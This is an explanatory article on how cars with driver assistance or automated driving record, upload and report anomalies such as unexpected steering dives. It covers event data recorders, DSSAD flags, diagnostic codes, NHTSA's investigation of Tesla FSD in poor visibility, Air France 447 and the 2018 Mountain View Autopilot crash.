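# Automatic reporting of abnormal behaviour by driving systems: whether cars should flag their own anomalies to developers, and which events count

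## How a car records, sends and reports what it did

Automatic reporting of abnormal behaviour means that a car sends its developer a record of something its driving system did wrong, or may have done wrong, without waiting for a driver's complaint or a crash investigation. Developers want these records because no test programme covers everything cars encounter on public roads. Authorities want some of them too, because a flaw in one car's software is probably present in every car running the same version. Whether an event reaches either of them depends on the car's equipment and on choices the developer made beforehand.

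A steering dive is a sudden, strong movement by a car's automated steering that the traffic situation does not call for. For example, a car may be steering itself along a clear two-lane country road at 100 km/h when the system suddenly turns the wheel hard towards the right-hand edge. The driver pulls the car back within about a second, and the journey continues without a collision. The driver will probably remember the event, but the developer may never hear of it.

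### The system at the wheel

This car could be using driver assistance or an automated driving system (ADS), and the role of the person in the driver's seat depends on which. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Driver assistance, which here means Level 2, steers and controls speed while a human supervises and stays ready to take over at any moment. An ADS, at Levels 3 to 5, performs the whole driving task within set conditions and needs no supervising driver. Regulators call that task the dynamic driving task, which GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, defines as the "real-time operational and tactical functions required to operate the vehicle". It covers steering, accelerating, slowing down and signalling. At Level 3 a person on board must still respond when the system requests a handover, but a Level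 4 robotaxi may have nobody on board who is able to take over.

In a car with driver assistance, the driver is expected to pull the wheel back when the car dives towards the verge, so the dive is easy to overlook. Drivers often override assistance to avoid a pothole or give a cyclist more room, and in the data these overrides can look much like one that keeps the car out of danger. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel would keep heading towards the verge unless its own software stopped it.

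The software in both kinds of system has three jobs. Perception turns the signals from cameras, radar and sometimes lidar (a laser range-finder) into an estimate of where the lane runs and what else is on the road. Planning chooses a path and a speed. Control converts the path into commands to the steering, brakes and motor. Some recent systems use a single neural network to do most of this at once, which blurs the boundaries, but the three names are still useful for locating a problem. If perception mistakes a repaired seam in the asphalt for a lane marking, planning draws a path down the middle of a lane that does not exist, and control follows that path accurately, so the car swerves even though no component has broken.

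### Six steps from the road to the authority

Between the dive and any official record of it lie six steps, and the event can drop out at each.

When a driver quickly corrects a car's abnormal behaviour, they prevent the damage that would have shown everyone else that something had gone wrong. A driver who reacts very early may feel only a twitch of the wheel and put it down to the wind or a rut in the road.

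Next, the car has to record what happened. Its computers continuously exchange steering angles, speeds and camera images, but they hold much of this in volatile memory, where new data constantly overwrite the old. If the designers did not arrange to save a signal, such as the perception system's estimate of lane position, nobody can recover it afterwards.

The third step needs a trigger, a condition that makes the car copy the working store into lasting memory. The saved sensor, video and control data is called a snapshot. A trigger that requires an impact will not fire during the dive. One that responds to sharp counter-steering by the driver would fire, but it would also fire on many harmless swerves.

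Then the car has to send the snapshot. Video files are large and mobile data costs money, so developers have reason to limit what each car uploads. The car may be out of coverage, or its owner may have declined to share data, and some recorders have no wireless link.

After a snapshot arrives, someone at the developer still has to examine it. A large fleet can produce more clips than engineers could watch, so software has to do much of the sorting. If the software files the dive under "driver took over", along with thousands of routine takeovers, engineers may never open the clip.

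Finally, the developer reports the event to an authority if it recognises that a rule covers the event. These rules differ between countries, and a dive that hurt nobody may stay in the developer's own files.

Losses in recording, saving, sending and examining events compound. If each step preserved 80 per cent of steering dives, an invented figure, about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would reach an engineer. If any step preserves none, improving the others achieves nothing. The most widespread recorder in today's cars sends practically no events of this kind.

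### The event data recorder

That device is the event data recorder (EDR), which usually shares a housing with the airbag controller. Although US rules do not require one, *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that 99.5 per cent of light vehicles of model year 2021 carried an EDR that met the federal standard. The recorder keeps the last few seconds of data in a buffer and writes them to permanent memory only when a crash, or something physically like one, occurs.

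Both major sets of rules define the moment when a recorder must save data in almost the same way. The US standard, in NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2023), requires it when the car's forward speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The same threshold applies to sideways changes if the recorder measures them. The recorder must also save data when an airbag, or another restraint that cannot be reset, deploys. *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), issued by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) and used in the European Union, applies the 8 km/h figure to both forward and sideways changes. It adds a trigger for devices that protect people outside the car, such as a bonnet that springs up when the car hits a pedestrian.

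The steering dive does not change the car's speed quickly enough to trigger the recorder. A change of 8 km/h, or 2.2 metres per second, in 0.15 seconds requires an average acceleration of about 15 metres per second squared, or 1.5 g. The tyres of an ordinary car on dry asphalt can produce roughly 1 g at best, so steering alone cannot reach the threshold; the car has to hit something. Even a violent dive at 0.4 g changes the sideways speed by only about 2 km/h in the same interval. The recorder saved nothing in the example because the driver reacted in time. If the driver had reacted too late and the car had struck a barrier, the recorder would very likely have saved the seconds before the impact.

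The US standard prescribes text for the owner's manual stating that the device stores data only in a "non-trivial crash situation", though the same text also mentions recording in "near crash-like situations", which could suggest that no crash is needed. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of work by the British research company TRL for the UK Department for Transport, describe conventional recorders as typically saving data only in crashes severe enough to deploy airbags. The rules also cover lesser impacts, but this description is closer to what survives, because the recorder must lock a record made with an airbag deployment, while later events may overwrite one made without.

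Even after a crash, the record of a dive would contain little data. Current rules require five seconds of data before the crash at two readings per second, which makes 11 readings of each signal. A one-second dive would appear in only two or three of them. The UN regulation requires the steering wheel angle and the status of each automated steering function (faulted, off, on but not controlling, or actively controlling), so an investigator could learn that the system was steering. The US standard requires no such status for driver assistance, and it covers the steering angle only if the maker chooses to record it. The angle alone doesn't show whether a person or a motor turned the wheel. Neither set of rules counts video as part of the record.

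NHTSA's 2024 rule will improve American recorders in one respect, by lengthening the record from five seconds to 20, at ten readings per second, or 201 readings of each signal. The rule rests partly on a Virginia Tech study, which found that the five-second record missed the start of the driver's steering in 88 per cent of road-departure crashes. Industry groups objected that older recorders in the sample registered only steering changes of more than 16 degrees. NHTSA stood by the study, though it agreed that smaller changes could matter, depending on the car's speed. The same researchers also used cars fitted with research instruments to study drivers who drifted out of their lane and recovered. Half of those episodes lasted no more than 3.2 seconds and nine in ten no more than 6 seconds, so a 20-second record would be several times as long as a steering dive.

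NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) delayed the requirement for a longer record. A quarter of a maker's newly built vehicles with recorders must now comply from September 2028, with full compliance due in September 2031 for most makers. One of the agency's reasons was that makers might switch off recorders they could not redesign in time, which they are allowed to do because recorders are optional. The events that trigger a recording have not changed. IIHS and HLDI, two research bodies funded by insurers, had asked for the activation of automatic emergency braking to count as a trigger, but NHTSA replied that this was outside the scope of the rulemaking.

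Crash investigators and police usually read an EDR, and they need special equipment and access to the car or the device. In the United States the data belong to the owner or lessee, and anyone else needs consent, a court order or one of a few statutory exceptions. The UN regulation requires the data to stay in the vehicle until someone lawfully retrieves them or newer data replace them. The EDR rules therefore do not provide for sending data to the developer, and they help people investigate only crashes they already know about.

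### The data storage system for automated driving

For vehicles with an ADS, regulators have devised a second recorder, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), mainly to establish who was driving. According to NHTSA, an EDR stores a time series for reconstructing a crash, whereas a DSSAD stores time-stamped flags that show whether a human or the ADS was driving. Chen and Hynd add that the flags also mark a set list of other events, including collisions and severe system failures, and that a triggering event starts a more detailed recording. If the flags show that the ADS was in control at the time of an incident, legal liability falls on the manufacturer, or in Great Britain on the company authorised as responsible for the self-driving vehicle, rather than on the person on board.

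A UN forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars on 24 June 2026 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), and manufacturers must monitor and report how their vehicles perform in service (UN News, 2026). A proposal made during the drafting called for the device to store images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs). Images of the road would help greatly in explaining a sudden swerve, since they could show whether there was anything to steer around.

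A DSSAD would probably record when a person took the wheel back from an ADS, but it would not record why. If the car in the example has only driver assistance, it may well have no DSSAD, because the device is part of the rules for higher levels of automation. The expected readers of its data are regulators, incident investigators and anyone who has to settle liability.

### The maker's own telemetry

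The third record is telemetry, the data that a vehicle sends wirelessly to its maker. It is the only one of the three normally meant to send information back to the software's developers. The maker decides which signals to collect, what triggers a snapshot, how much video to include and how long to keep it, subject to privacy law and what the owner has agreed to. Unlike thresholds set by regulation, these choices can often be changed with a software update.

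Telemetry could therefore capture the steering dive in full: the camera images, the lane that perception estimated, the path that planning chose, the steering command, and the force with which the driver resisted it. It could also contain nothing, or only a line noting when the driver took over. Outsiders usually cannot tell which. The US recorder standard does not settle the matter, and NHTSA said only, in 2024, that manufacturers may continue to log data from modern safety features in other vehicle systems. The maker's own engineers and sorting software normally read the data. An authority generally sees it only when the maker submits it or the authority demands it in an investigation.

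### Detecting, sending and reporting

Much argument about these systems confuses three questions. One is the technical question of whether the car, or anyone who later has its data, can detect the event at all. For the dive, this means distinguishing an unwanted steering movement from a justified one, and a driver who took over to avoid danger from one who did so on a whim.

A developer has to judge which events are worth sending from the car, because each upload uses bandwidth, storage and staff time and reveals something about the driver's life. Near misses are the disputed case. The law determines whether the developer must then report an event to an authority, and the requirements can differ between jurisdictions.

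The answers can differ. Software can easily detect a driver's light touch on the brake, but hardly anyone would want a report of each one. A scrape against a parked car may have to be reported even if it is too gentle for the sensors to register. A developer could have complete video of the steering dive and no duty to report it to the authorities, or could meet every legal duty without knowing the dive happened.

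## Abnormal behaviour, logged events, and events the system classifies as errors

Two engineers can agree that a car swerved towards the verge but disagree about whether its driving system made an error, because "error" can mean that a part broke or that the car went where no sensible driver would have taken it. The car's software can apply only the tests its programmers gave it, so the standard they choose determines which recorded events it labels as errors.

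### Faults, failures and functional insufficiencies

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines most of the vocabulary. It sets the conditions for approving the ADS of fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles that work within a fixed area. The regulation does not cover driver assistance, but its terms are just as useful for a car with a supervising driver. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), reworded a few neighbouring definitions but did not change these.

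A fault is "an abnormal condition that can cause a failure", and it can be in hardware or software. A failure occurs when a fault makes a component or system stop behaving as intended. A cracked solder joint in the steering motor's controller is a fault from the day it forms, even if the motor works for another year. The failure occurs when the joint opens and the motor stops responding.

Malfunctioning behaviour is a wider term, meaning a failure or any "unintended behaviour" of a component or system, measured against its design intent. Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that malfunctioning behaviour causes. The regulation treats risk as unreasonable if its overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations.

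Operational safety concerns hazards that arise without any system fault. They can come from fog, shadows, low sun, the state of the road, or foreseeable mistakes by passengers or other road users. They can also come from functional insufficiencies, which are design limits that cause a hazard even though no component is broken. The regulation's examples are false and missed detections. The term is from ISO 21448, an international standard on the safety of the intended functionality, which covers both gaps in the specification, where the designers did not work out what the system should do, and limits of performance, where the technology cannot do what the designers intended. Either can stay hidden until particular road conditions expose it.

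If the dive began because the perception system mistook the repaired seam for a lane marking, the seam exposed a functional insufficiency, and there was no fault or failure.

Whether the dive was also malfunctioning behaviour is harder to settle. If "design intent" means the system's purpose of keeping the car in its lane, leaving the lane was clearly unintended. If it means the specified behaviour of each component, the perception system behaved as intended if its designers expected it to detect an occasional false line. The regulation lists false detections among hazards "without system faults", which favours the second reading but does not rule out the first. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping, uses "malfunction" more broadly. It says that a single "perception malfunction without failure" should not lead to a hazardous event, which implies that a system can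 malfunction even when every part is in working order.

### Four standards for calling behaviour abnormal

Behaviour is abnormal only in relation to some standard, and people who discuss driving systems use at least four.

The design specification is the set of written requirements, such as a limit on steering torque or a rule that the car stay between the lane lines. Engineers can check behaviour against it precisely, but it does not cover situations that nobody foresaw.

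The system's own plan is the path its planning software has just computed. Other software can compare the car's measured position with the planned one many times a second, and a large difference means the car is not following the plan. This check takes little computation and needs no human, but it cannot detect errors in the plan itself.

A statistical norm measures how unusual the behaviour is. If sideways acceleration on a certain straight normally has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.04 g (an invented figure), a dive at 0.4 g is ten standard deviations from the mean. Rarity is a reason to look at an event, but it does not prove that the behaviour was wrong, and common behaviour can also be wrong.

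The last standard is the judgement of a competent driver who saw the same road. UN Regulation 157 applies it to collisions. When active, the system must respond to any collision that requires a response under traffic rules and that a "competent and careful human driver" could be expected to recognise. This standard comes closest to what most people mean by good or bad driving, but it takes the most work to apply because a person, or a very good model of one, has to assess each situation.

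The standards give different verdicts on four events that might look similar from the back seat.

| Event | Design specification | System's own plan | Statistical norm | Competent driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dive along a path built on a misread lane line | Disputed: each part works within its limits, but the car leaves its lane | Normal | Abnormal | Abnormal |
| Swerve round a child who runs into the road | Normal | Normal | Abnormal | Normal |
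| Braking for nothing | Disputed if the specification tolerates some false alarms | Normal | Abnormal, unless cars often brake there | Abnormal |
| Steering motor fault that turns the wheel | Abnormal | Abnormal | Abnormal | Abnormal |

Comparing the car's movement with its plan or with the statistical norm does not distinguish the dive from the swerve round the child. In both cases the car follows its plan and moves in a way that is rare for that stretch of road. The difference is whether a child was there, and developers cannot tell that from steering data alone.

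An error that a whole fleet makes can look normal when measured against that fleet's own average. If every car in a fleet braked for the shadow of the same bridge each sunny afternoon, only a comparison with human drivers would expose the error. Developers know the general problem of unnecessary braking well. NHTSA asked Tesla about it in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July 2026 letter about Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver assistance system. The agency requested details of every change Tesla had made to reduce braking for false detections in poor visibility, and of any resulting loss in the detection of real hazards.

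The motor fault violates all four standards if it moves the car. If a duplicate winding in the motor takes over at once, the car continues straight ahead and the fault violates only the specification. A car can therefore have a fault and still drive normally. It can also drive abnormally without a fault, as in the case of the misread seam.

With driver assistance, the person at the wheel is formally responsible for making the competent driver's judgement. In its introduction to the UN regulation on these systems, UNECE states that drivers must permanently monitor both the environment and "vehicle/system performance". The driver in the example did so and reached a judgement in about a second, but the data contain only the force applied to the steering wheel, without the reason for it.

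### How software labels an event as an error

Most self-classified errors start as a condition that a programmer wrote down in advance. A car's control units store diagnostic trouble codes, short codes that each name a particular fault, when a test fails for long enough. The steering controller might compare the torque it commanded with the torque it measured:

|commanded torque − measured torque| > 2 newton metres, for at least 0.5 seconds

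The figures are invented, but the form is typical. The hold time is needed because a pothole or electrical noise can disturb a reading for a few milliseconds, and storing a code for every disturbance would send healthy cars to the workshop. Many controllers use a counter that rises with each failed test and falls with each passed one. Some store a provisional code and confirm it only if the fault returns on a later journey.

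Under this rule, a motor fault that jerks the wheel for 0.3 seconds and then clears would leave no code, although a car at 100 km/h travels more than eight metres in that time. The dive over the asphalt seam would also leave no code, however long it lasted, because the motor delivered the torque that the software commanded and the difference stayed close to zero.

Other labels come from neural networks trained to recognise a condition such as glare on a camera. The network produces a confidence value, such as 0.83, and the software raises an alert if the value passes a cutoff. Two almost identical scenes can therefore get different labels if their values fall on either side of it. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for these cutoffs and for the number of correct alarms, false alarms and misses.

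An automated lane keeping system under UN Regulation 157 must also check itself continuously. By definition, this self-check looks for system failures and checks how far the sensors can detect things. Neither test would catch the seam, which the camera saw clearly and from a good distance.

### What a DSSAD must flag

UN Regulation 157 contains a detailed public list of what an automated system must record about its own operation. It applies to systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads that have separated carriageways and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The country road in the running example is outside its scope, so for this purpose the dive has to happen on a motorway while an ADS is driving. The list has 16 kinds of entry, which differ in how much they depend on the system's own judgement.

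| Event the DSSAD must flag | Does the flag depend on the system's own judgement? |
|---|---|
| Activation of the system | No |
| Deactivation by the driver, through the off switch, steering, accelerator or brake | Not for the switch; a steering input must pass a programmed force and duration |
| Request for the driver to take over, with the reason | Yes for unplanned events, an unavailable driver or a system failure; hardly for an unfastened belt or the driver's use of pedals or indicator |
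| Reduction or suppression of the driver's input | Yes: the system must have detected that the input creates an imminent collision risk |
| Start of an emergency manoeuvre; end of an emergency manoeuvre | Yes: the system must have detected an imminent collision risk |
| Trigger of the event data recorder | Hardly: it follows from a measured change of speed or a deployed restraint |
| Involvement in a detected collision | Yes |
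| Start of a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally a controlled stop | Yes: it follows a severe failure or an unanswered request to take over |
| Severe failure of the lane keeping system; severe failure of the vehicle | Yes |
| Start, end and abortion of a lane change; start and end of an intentional lane crossing | Yes, in the sense that the system must have planned the movement |

Except for an aborted lane change, the lane-change and lane-crossing flags generally have to be kept only if a more serious event, such as a detected collision, follows within 30 seconds.

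The word "detected" leaves a gap in the collision entry. The regulation requires the system to respond to collisions that a human driver could recognise, but requires the recorder to flag only those the system itself detects. If the sensors miss a scrape that a careful driver would notice, the system breaches its duty to respond and the recorder doesn't flag the collision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, regulators revised the text in 2021 after discussing how to interpret "detectable collision".

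A "severe failure" is equally narrow. For the lane keeping system, it means a very improbable failure that affects safe operation, of the kind associated with essential parts such as an electronic control unit. A single sensor failure counts only if something else makes it dangerous. Severe vehicle failures include loss of power, brake failure and a sudden loss of tyre pressure. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists a Dutch drafting proposal from January 2020 to clarify the term. Under any likely reading, the term does not cover a working camera following a seam in the road.

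The regulation has flags for intentional lane crossings but no entry for crossings the system did not plan. During the motorway dive, the car would cross the real lane line while the software still estimated that it was inside its lane.

The recorder would probably store a deactivation, with "override on steering control" as the reason. The entry would include the date, the time to within a second and the software version. The regulation does not require it to include the steering angle, the estimated lane or the planned path. A driver who steered towards an exit would produce the same entry. A correction too light or too brief to pass the override threshold might produce no entry.

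These gaps matter because the recorder is meant to do more than show who was driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that the main aim of DSSAD data was to evaluate safety performance and to identify when the ADS was in control, with liability only a possible further use. The list works well for showing who was in control but is weaker for evaluating safety, because it captures poor driving mainly when the system's own tests register it. Chen and Hynd say it is a challenge to choose a dataset that would also explain near misses.

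### Logged or not, classified or not

A logged event is anything in the recorded data, whether or not software or a person has judged it. A self-classified error is an event the system's own software has labelled a fault, failure or emergency. An event can have either property without the other, so there are four combinations.

| | Classified as an error | Not classified as an error |
|---|---|---|
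| **Logged** | A steering motor fault, with a stored code and sensor data from the same seconds | The steering dive, in a car that saves a snapshot when the driver steers sharply against the system |
| **Not logged** | A fault that lights a warning lamp for a moment and whose code the car does not keep | The steering dive, in a car that saves nothing |

A DSSAD overwrites its oldest entries when it is full. A note in UN Regulation 157 mentions 2,500 time-stamped entries as a possible requirement, a number estimated to cover about six months of use. A fault flag from last year could therefore be overwritten before anyone asks for it.

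The dive belongs in the right-hand column either way. Better telemetry can move it from the bottom row to the top, so that an engineer can study it. Moving it to the left-hand column requires a new test in the software or a different kind of check, and more storage alone provides neither.

A missing error flag is only as informative as the tests behind it. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in ten sharp takeovers follows an error by the driving system, and that the software never raises a false flag. If its tests catch 95 per cent of these errors, the chance that an unflagged takeover followed an error falls from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent (0.1 × 0.05 ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9)). If its tests catch none of them, the chance stays at 10 per cent. A developer who wants to treat a missing flag as evidence that the system made no error needs the real figures for each type of error, because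 tests that find almost every motor fault may find no misread lane lines.

The fact that the car stayed on the road is a poor reason to ignore the event, because the next driver may be slower and every car with the same software may react to the same seam. Regulators also expect hazards from systems in which nothing has broken, as the legal category of operational safety shows. A developer might fairly reply that the car and driver together worked as intended, since driver assistance is designed for use with a supervising human and the human supervised. That is a reasonable point in an argument about legal defects.

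### Air France 447: what fault messages can convey

Aircraft have sent automatic fault reports to their operators for much longer than cars have, and the loss of Air France flight 447 shows how much such reports can leave out. The Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board.

The *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, traces the sequence back to ice crystals that blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The speed readings then disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode called alternate law. While the captain was out of the cockpit, the two copilots made "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path", according to investigators quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France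 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots never referred to it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*.

While this was happening, the aircraft's data link was sending maintenance messages to the airline. In its first interim report, of July 2009, BEA counted 26 messages from the flight, 24 of which arrived between 2.10 and 2.15 in the morning. The other two had arrived the evening before and concerned a mismatch between the aircraft's toilet layout and the layout entered in one of its systems.

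The final report describes how the airline's staff interpreted the messages. At 4.46, about two and a half hours after the cockpit recording ends, a maintenance supervisor asked colleagues to allow for the aircraft being unavailable because of severe turbulence. At 5.17 the supervisor asked the maintenance centre what the failure messages meant. An officer there replied that the problem seemed to be in the pitot probes, that there had been several warnings about the flight controls, and that he knew of similar cases in which aircraft had flown through storms. He added that there had been no message about a failure of the communication system.

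His diagnosis of the probes was correct, but the messages had not made it clear to the airline that the aircraft had stalled and crashed, because they listed failed or doubtful components and not the flight path or the pilots' control inputs. The absence of a communication fault message did not show that the aircraft was intact, since a destroyed aircraft cannot report a radio fault. BEA concluded that the impact was not survivable, so a better reading of the messages would not have saved anyone. It might have shortened the delay before the search, though that delay had several other causes, including slow coordination between air traffic control centres.

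Investigators could explain the accident only after they recovered the flight recorders from the seabed in May 2011. According to the BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), the information available until then had given them no hope of a complete understanding. The data recorder held around 1,300 parameters. Fault messages from two of the aircraft's flight computers had no accurate times, so the investigators had to line them up with the recorders' data. Once aligned, the messages helped to establish the state of the individual probes and what the copilot on the right could see on his display.

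The aircraft's tests also had the same structure as a car's diagnostic codes. Its standby instrument treated its speed reading as valid, even if it was wrong, until the measured pressure fell below a threshold. It then displayed a warning flag and sent a message to the maintenance computer. When BEA studied 13 earlier cases of unreliable airspeed on similar aircraft, it found two in which an autopilot was re-engaged while two speed readings agreed but were both wrong.

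The comparison with the dive understates the car's problem. Engineers had foreseen that airspeed readings might disagree, and had written tests that reported disagreements within minutes of the first symptoms. A car may have no such test for a lane estimate that is confident, consistent and wrong, in which case its developer would not receive even a misleading fault message.

### Data that exist but cannot be found

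An event can also be logged and sent to the developer without anyone being able to find it. In March 2026 NHTSA completed the first stage of an investigation into crashes in poor visibility with FSD engaged, and opened a deeper one. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the NHTSA notice that closed the first stage, covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. It records that Tesla had described internal "data and labeling limitations" that prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with the system engaged. NHTSA believes that this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it examined. The agency does not explain the limitations or say how many crashes were missed, so their effect is unclear.

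A label is a searchable tag on a record, such as "collision" or "driver assistance on". Without labels, someone has to open the records one by one. At two minutes per clip, reviewing a million clips would take one person more than 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of full-time work. In practice, engineers search by label, so a record with a wrong or missing label does not appear in the results.

NHTSA's letter of July 2026 shows how demanding a proper search can be. It counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time from 15 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A database that stored only the driving mode at impact would list many of these crashes as manual driving, because drivers tend to grab the wheel when they see a crash coming. The letter also counts crashes in which a Tesla hit nothing but contributed to another vehicle's crash by steering or braking. A search for impacts would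 miss these because the Tesla's sensors would not have registered one.

Reduced visibility is even harder to search for. NHTSA accepts evidence of it from the vehicle's own detection, a later assessment or a customer's allegation. If the software did not recognise the glare, the car's record will have no tag for it, and the only evidence may be a sentence in a complaint stored in another database. Engineers would have to match the complaint to the car's record by vehicle and time. Labels may also change between software versions, so a search for the current label would miss older records. Any of these problems could plausibly occur in any fleet, and Tesla's difficulty may have had one of these causes or a different one.

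The letter lists the evidence requested for each crash: EDR data, logs from the car's internal network, video, consumer complaints and any other source that might show vehicle control or the system's intended path. Someone who combined these for the steering dive could see that the planned path ran towards the verge. But the dive would not appear in a search for collisions, and a search for takeovers would return it among thousands of others.

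In the letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla to count the alerts about degraded visibility in each crash journey and to classify each one as visual, visual with sound, or "Non-Driver Facing". The last type would be an alert that the software records without showing it to the driver. The request does not establish that any such alerts occurred in these crashes, but it does mean that a driver's honest statement that no warning appeared cannot settle whether the software had classified something as wrong. Only someone with access to the log could check.

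## How a driving system can miss a problem it has caused

A car can report its own steering error only if some part of it has information that conflicts with the driving software's picture of the road. With the misread asphalt seam, there may be no such information, because the lane estimate, the planned path and the car's movement all agree. In other cases the information exists, but the software ignores it or links it to the wrong cause. Investigators have documented both problems in crashes on public roads.

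### Monitors that share the driving software's errors

A monitor is software or hardware that checks whether the driving system is working properly. It is most useful if it tends to fail at different times from the system it checks. Suppose a monitor compares the car's position with the lane lines, but gets those lines from the same neural network that the planning software uses. If the network mistakes a seam in the road for a lane line, the monitor will register the car as centred in its lane and report no problem.

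Invented figures can illustrate the effect of a monitor sharing the driving system's error. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a month and makes one steering dive per million miles, or 100 dives a month. A monitor with its own source of information might miss 10 per cent of them, leaving 10 unrecognised, while one that shares the faulty lane estimate might miss 90 per cent, leaving 90.

Most real monitors would probably fall in between. If a monitor shared the error behind a quarter of the dives, it would miss 0.3 dives per million miles (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1). An engineer who had tested it only on motor faults, and measured a miss rate of 10 per cent, would underestimate the number of missed dives by a factor of three.

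NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD in poor visibility concerns a monitor that may have this weakness. Tesla began replacing cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021. According to NHTSA, Tesla also developed a degradation detection system, meant to warn the driver when glare, airborne dust or similar conditions impair the cameras. The agency has asked Tesla what part each sensor plays, so it is not yet clear how independent the detector is of the cameras it monitors. In a car that sees the road only through cameras, the detector has little other data to use.

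An image that low sun has turned almost white is easy to recognise as bad, but one taken through thin dust is harder. If the dust hides a vehicle ahead, the camera can produce a plausible image of an empty road, with no obvious fault for the driving software or the monitor to detect.

NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, based on four crashes. By March 2026 the investigation included nine, one of them fatal, and Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reported that the agency was examining whether six more were related. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

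A shared error would produce this pattern, because the car would fail to detect both the obstacle and whatever was obscuring it. However, the investigation started from crashes, which weakens this evidence. If the monitor detected the glare in time and the driver took over, there was probably no crash for NHTSA to count. The nine crashes therefore cannot be used to estimate what share of dangerous situations the monitor misses.

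Tesla started work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash happened. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. When NHTSA closed the first stage of the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

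The company has also said publicly that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates degradation from glare. If so, both the driving software and the monitor would benefit. But fog and dust scatter light before it reaches the camera, so a better reading of the sensor cannot restore all the lost detail.

When it opened the second stage, NHTSA (2026) said it would assess whether the system alerts drivers "with sufficient time to respond". A log that only confirms an alert is not enough to assess this, so NHTSA's letter of July 2026 asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured area after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and the end of automated control. At 100 km/h, the car travels 28 metres during each second of that sequence.

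The confidence cutoffs that NHTSA has requested affect the timing of alerts as well as their accuracy. Raising the cutoff reduces false alarms but delays the alert when fog thickens gradually. In a hypothetical case where dangerous visibility occurred once every 5,000 miles and false alerts once every 100, a driver would get 50 false alerts for every real one and might reasonably stop paying attention to the alerts. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether anyone tested the effect on drivers.

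Two of NHTSA's other requests are directly relevant to whether the monitor shares the driving software's errors. The agency wants Tesla to describe any conditions of reduced visibility that the system cannot recognise, and to provide the material behind an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone, although the title is not evidence of what the company knew. Radar is a separate source of information that a camera-based monitor lacks. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. An investigation at this stage can lead to a recall, but opening it did not establish that the system has a defect.

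### A correct response to the wrong lane

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X left its lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, and hit a crash attenuator, a cushioning device in front of a concrete barrier. The driver, who was using Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance system, died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds before the crash from data stored in the car.

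The car was following another vehicle at about 105 km/h as it approached an exit lane that split off to the left. A gore, a long triangle of paved road not meant for traffic, separated the exit from the through lane and widened towards the barrier. The line along the gore's right edge had faded and was harder to see than the one on the left. About 170 metres from the attenuator, 5.9 seconds before impact, Autopilot turned the steering wheel 5.6 degrees to the left and the car moved into the gore.

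Two seconds later the system no longer detected a vehicle ahead. The driver had set a cruising speed of 75 mph (121 km/h), so the car accelerated, as it should on a clear road. It hit the attenuator at 70.8 mph (114 km/h).

GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, an article on the NTSB's findings, adds that about 3.5 seconds before the crash the system had reacquired a right-hand lane line with high confidence. It was then tracking the two edge lines of the gore, which is not a traffic lane, and the car was close to the middle. Software that judged lane keeping by its confidence in the lines and the car's distance from them would not have detected a problem.

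The other monitors did not help either. Tesla had not designed its forward collision warning or automatic braking to detect a crash attenuator, and neither responded. A separate check measured the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. At that speed, and behind another vehicle, it would give its first visual warning only after three minutes without detecting any force, and it had detected none for about six seconds when the car crashed.

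The NTSB attributed the steering movement to limitations in the software that processed the camera images. It also found that the driver had failed to respond, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on the system. Both findings matter for responsibility, but a more attentive driver would only have steered back, and the software still would not have detected its error. The record would have contained a driver's correction instead of a crash.

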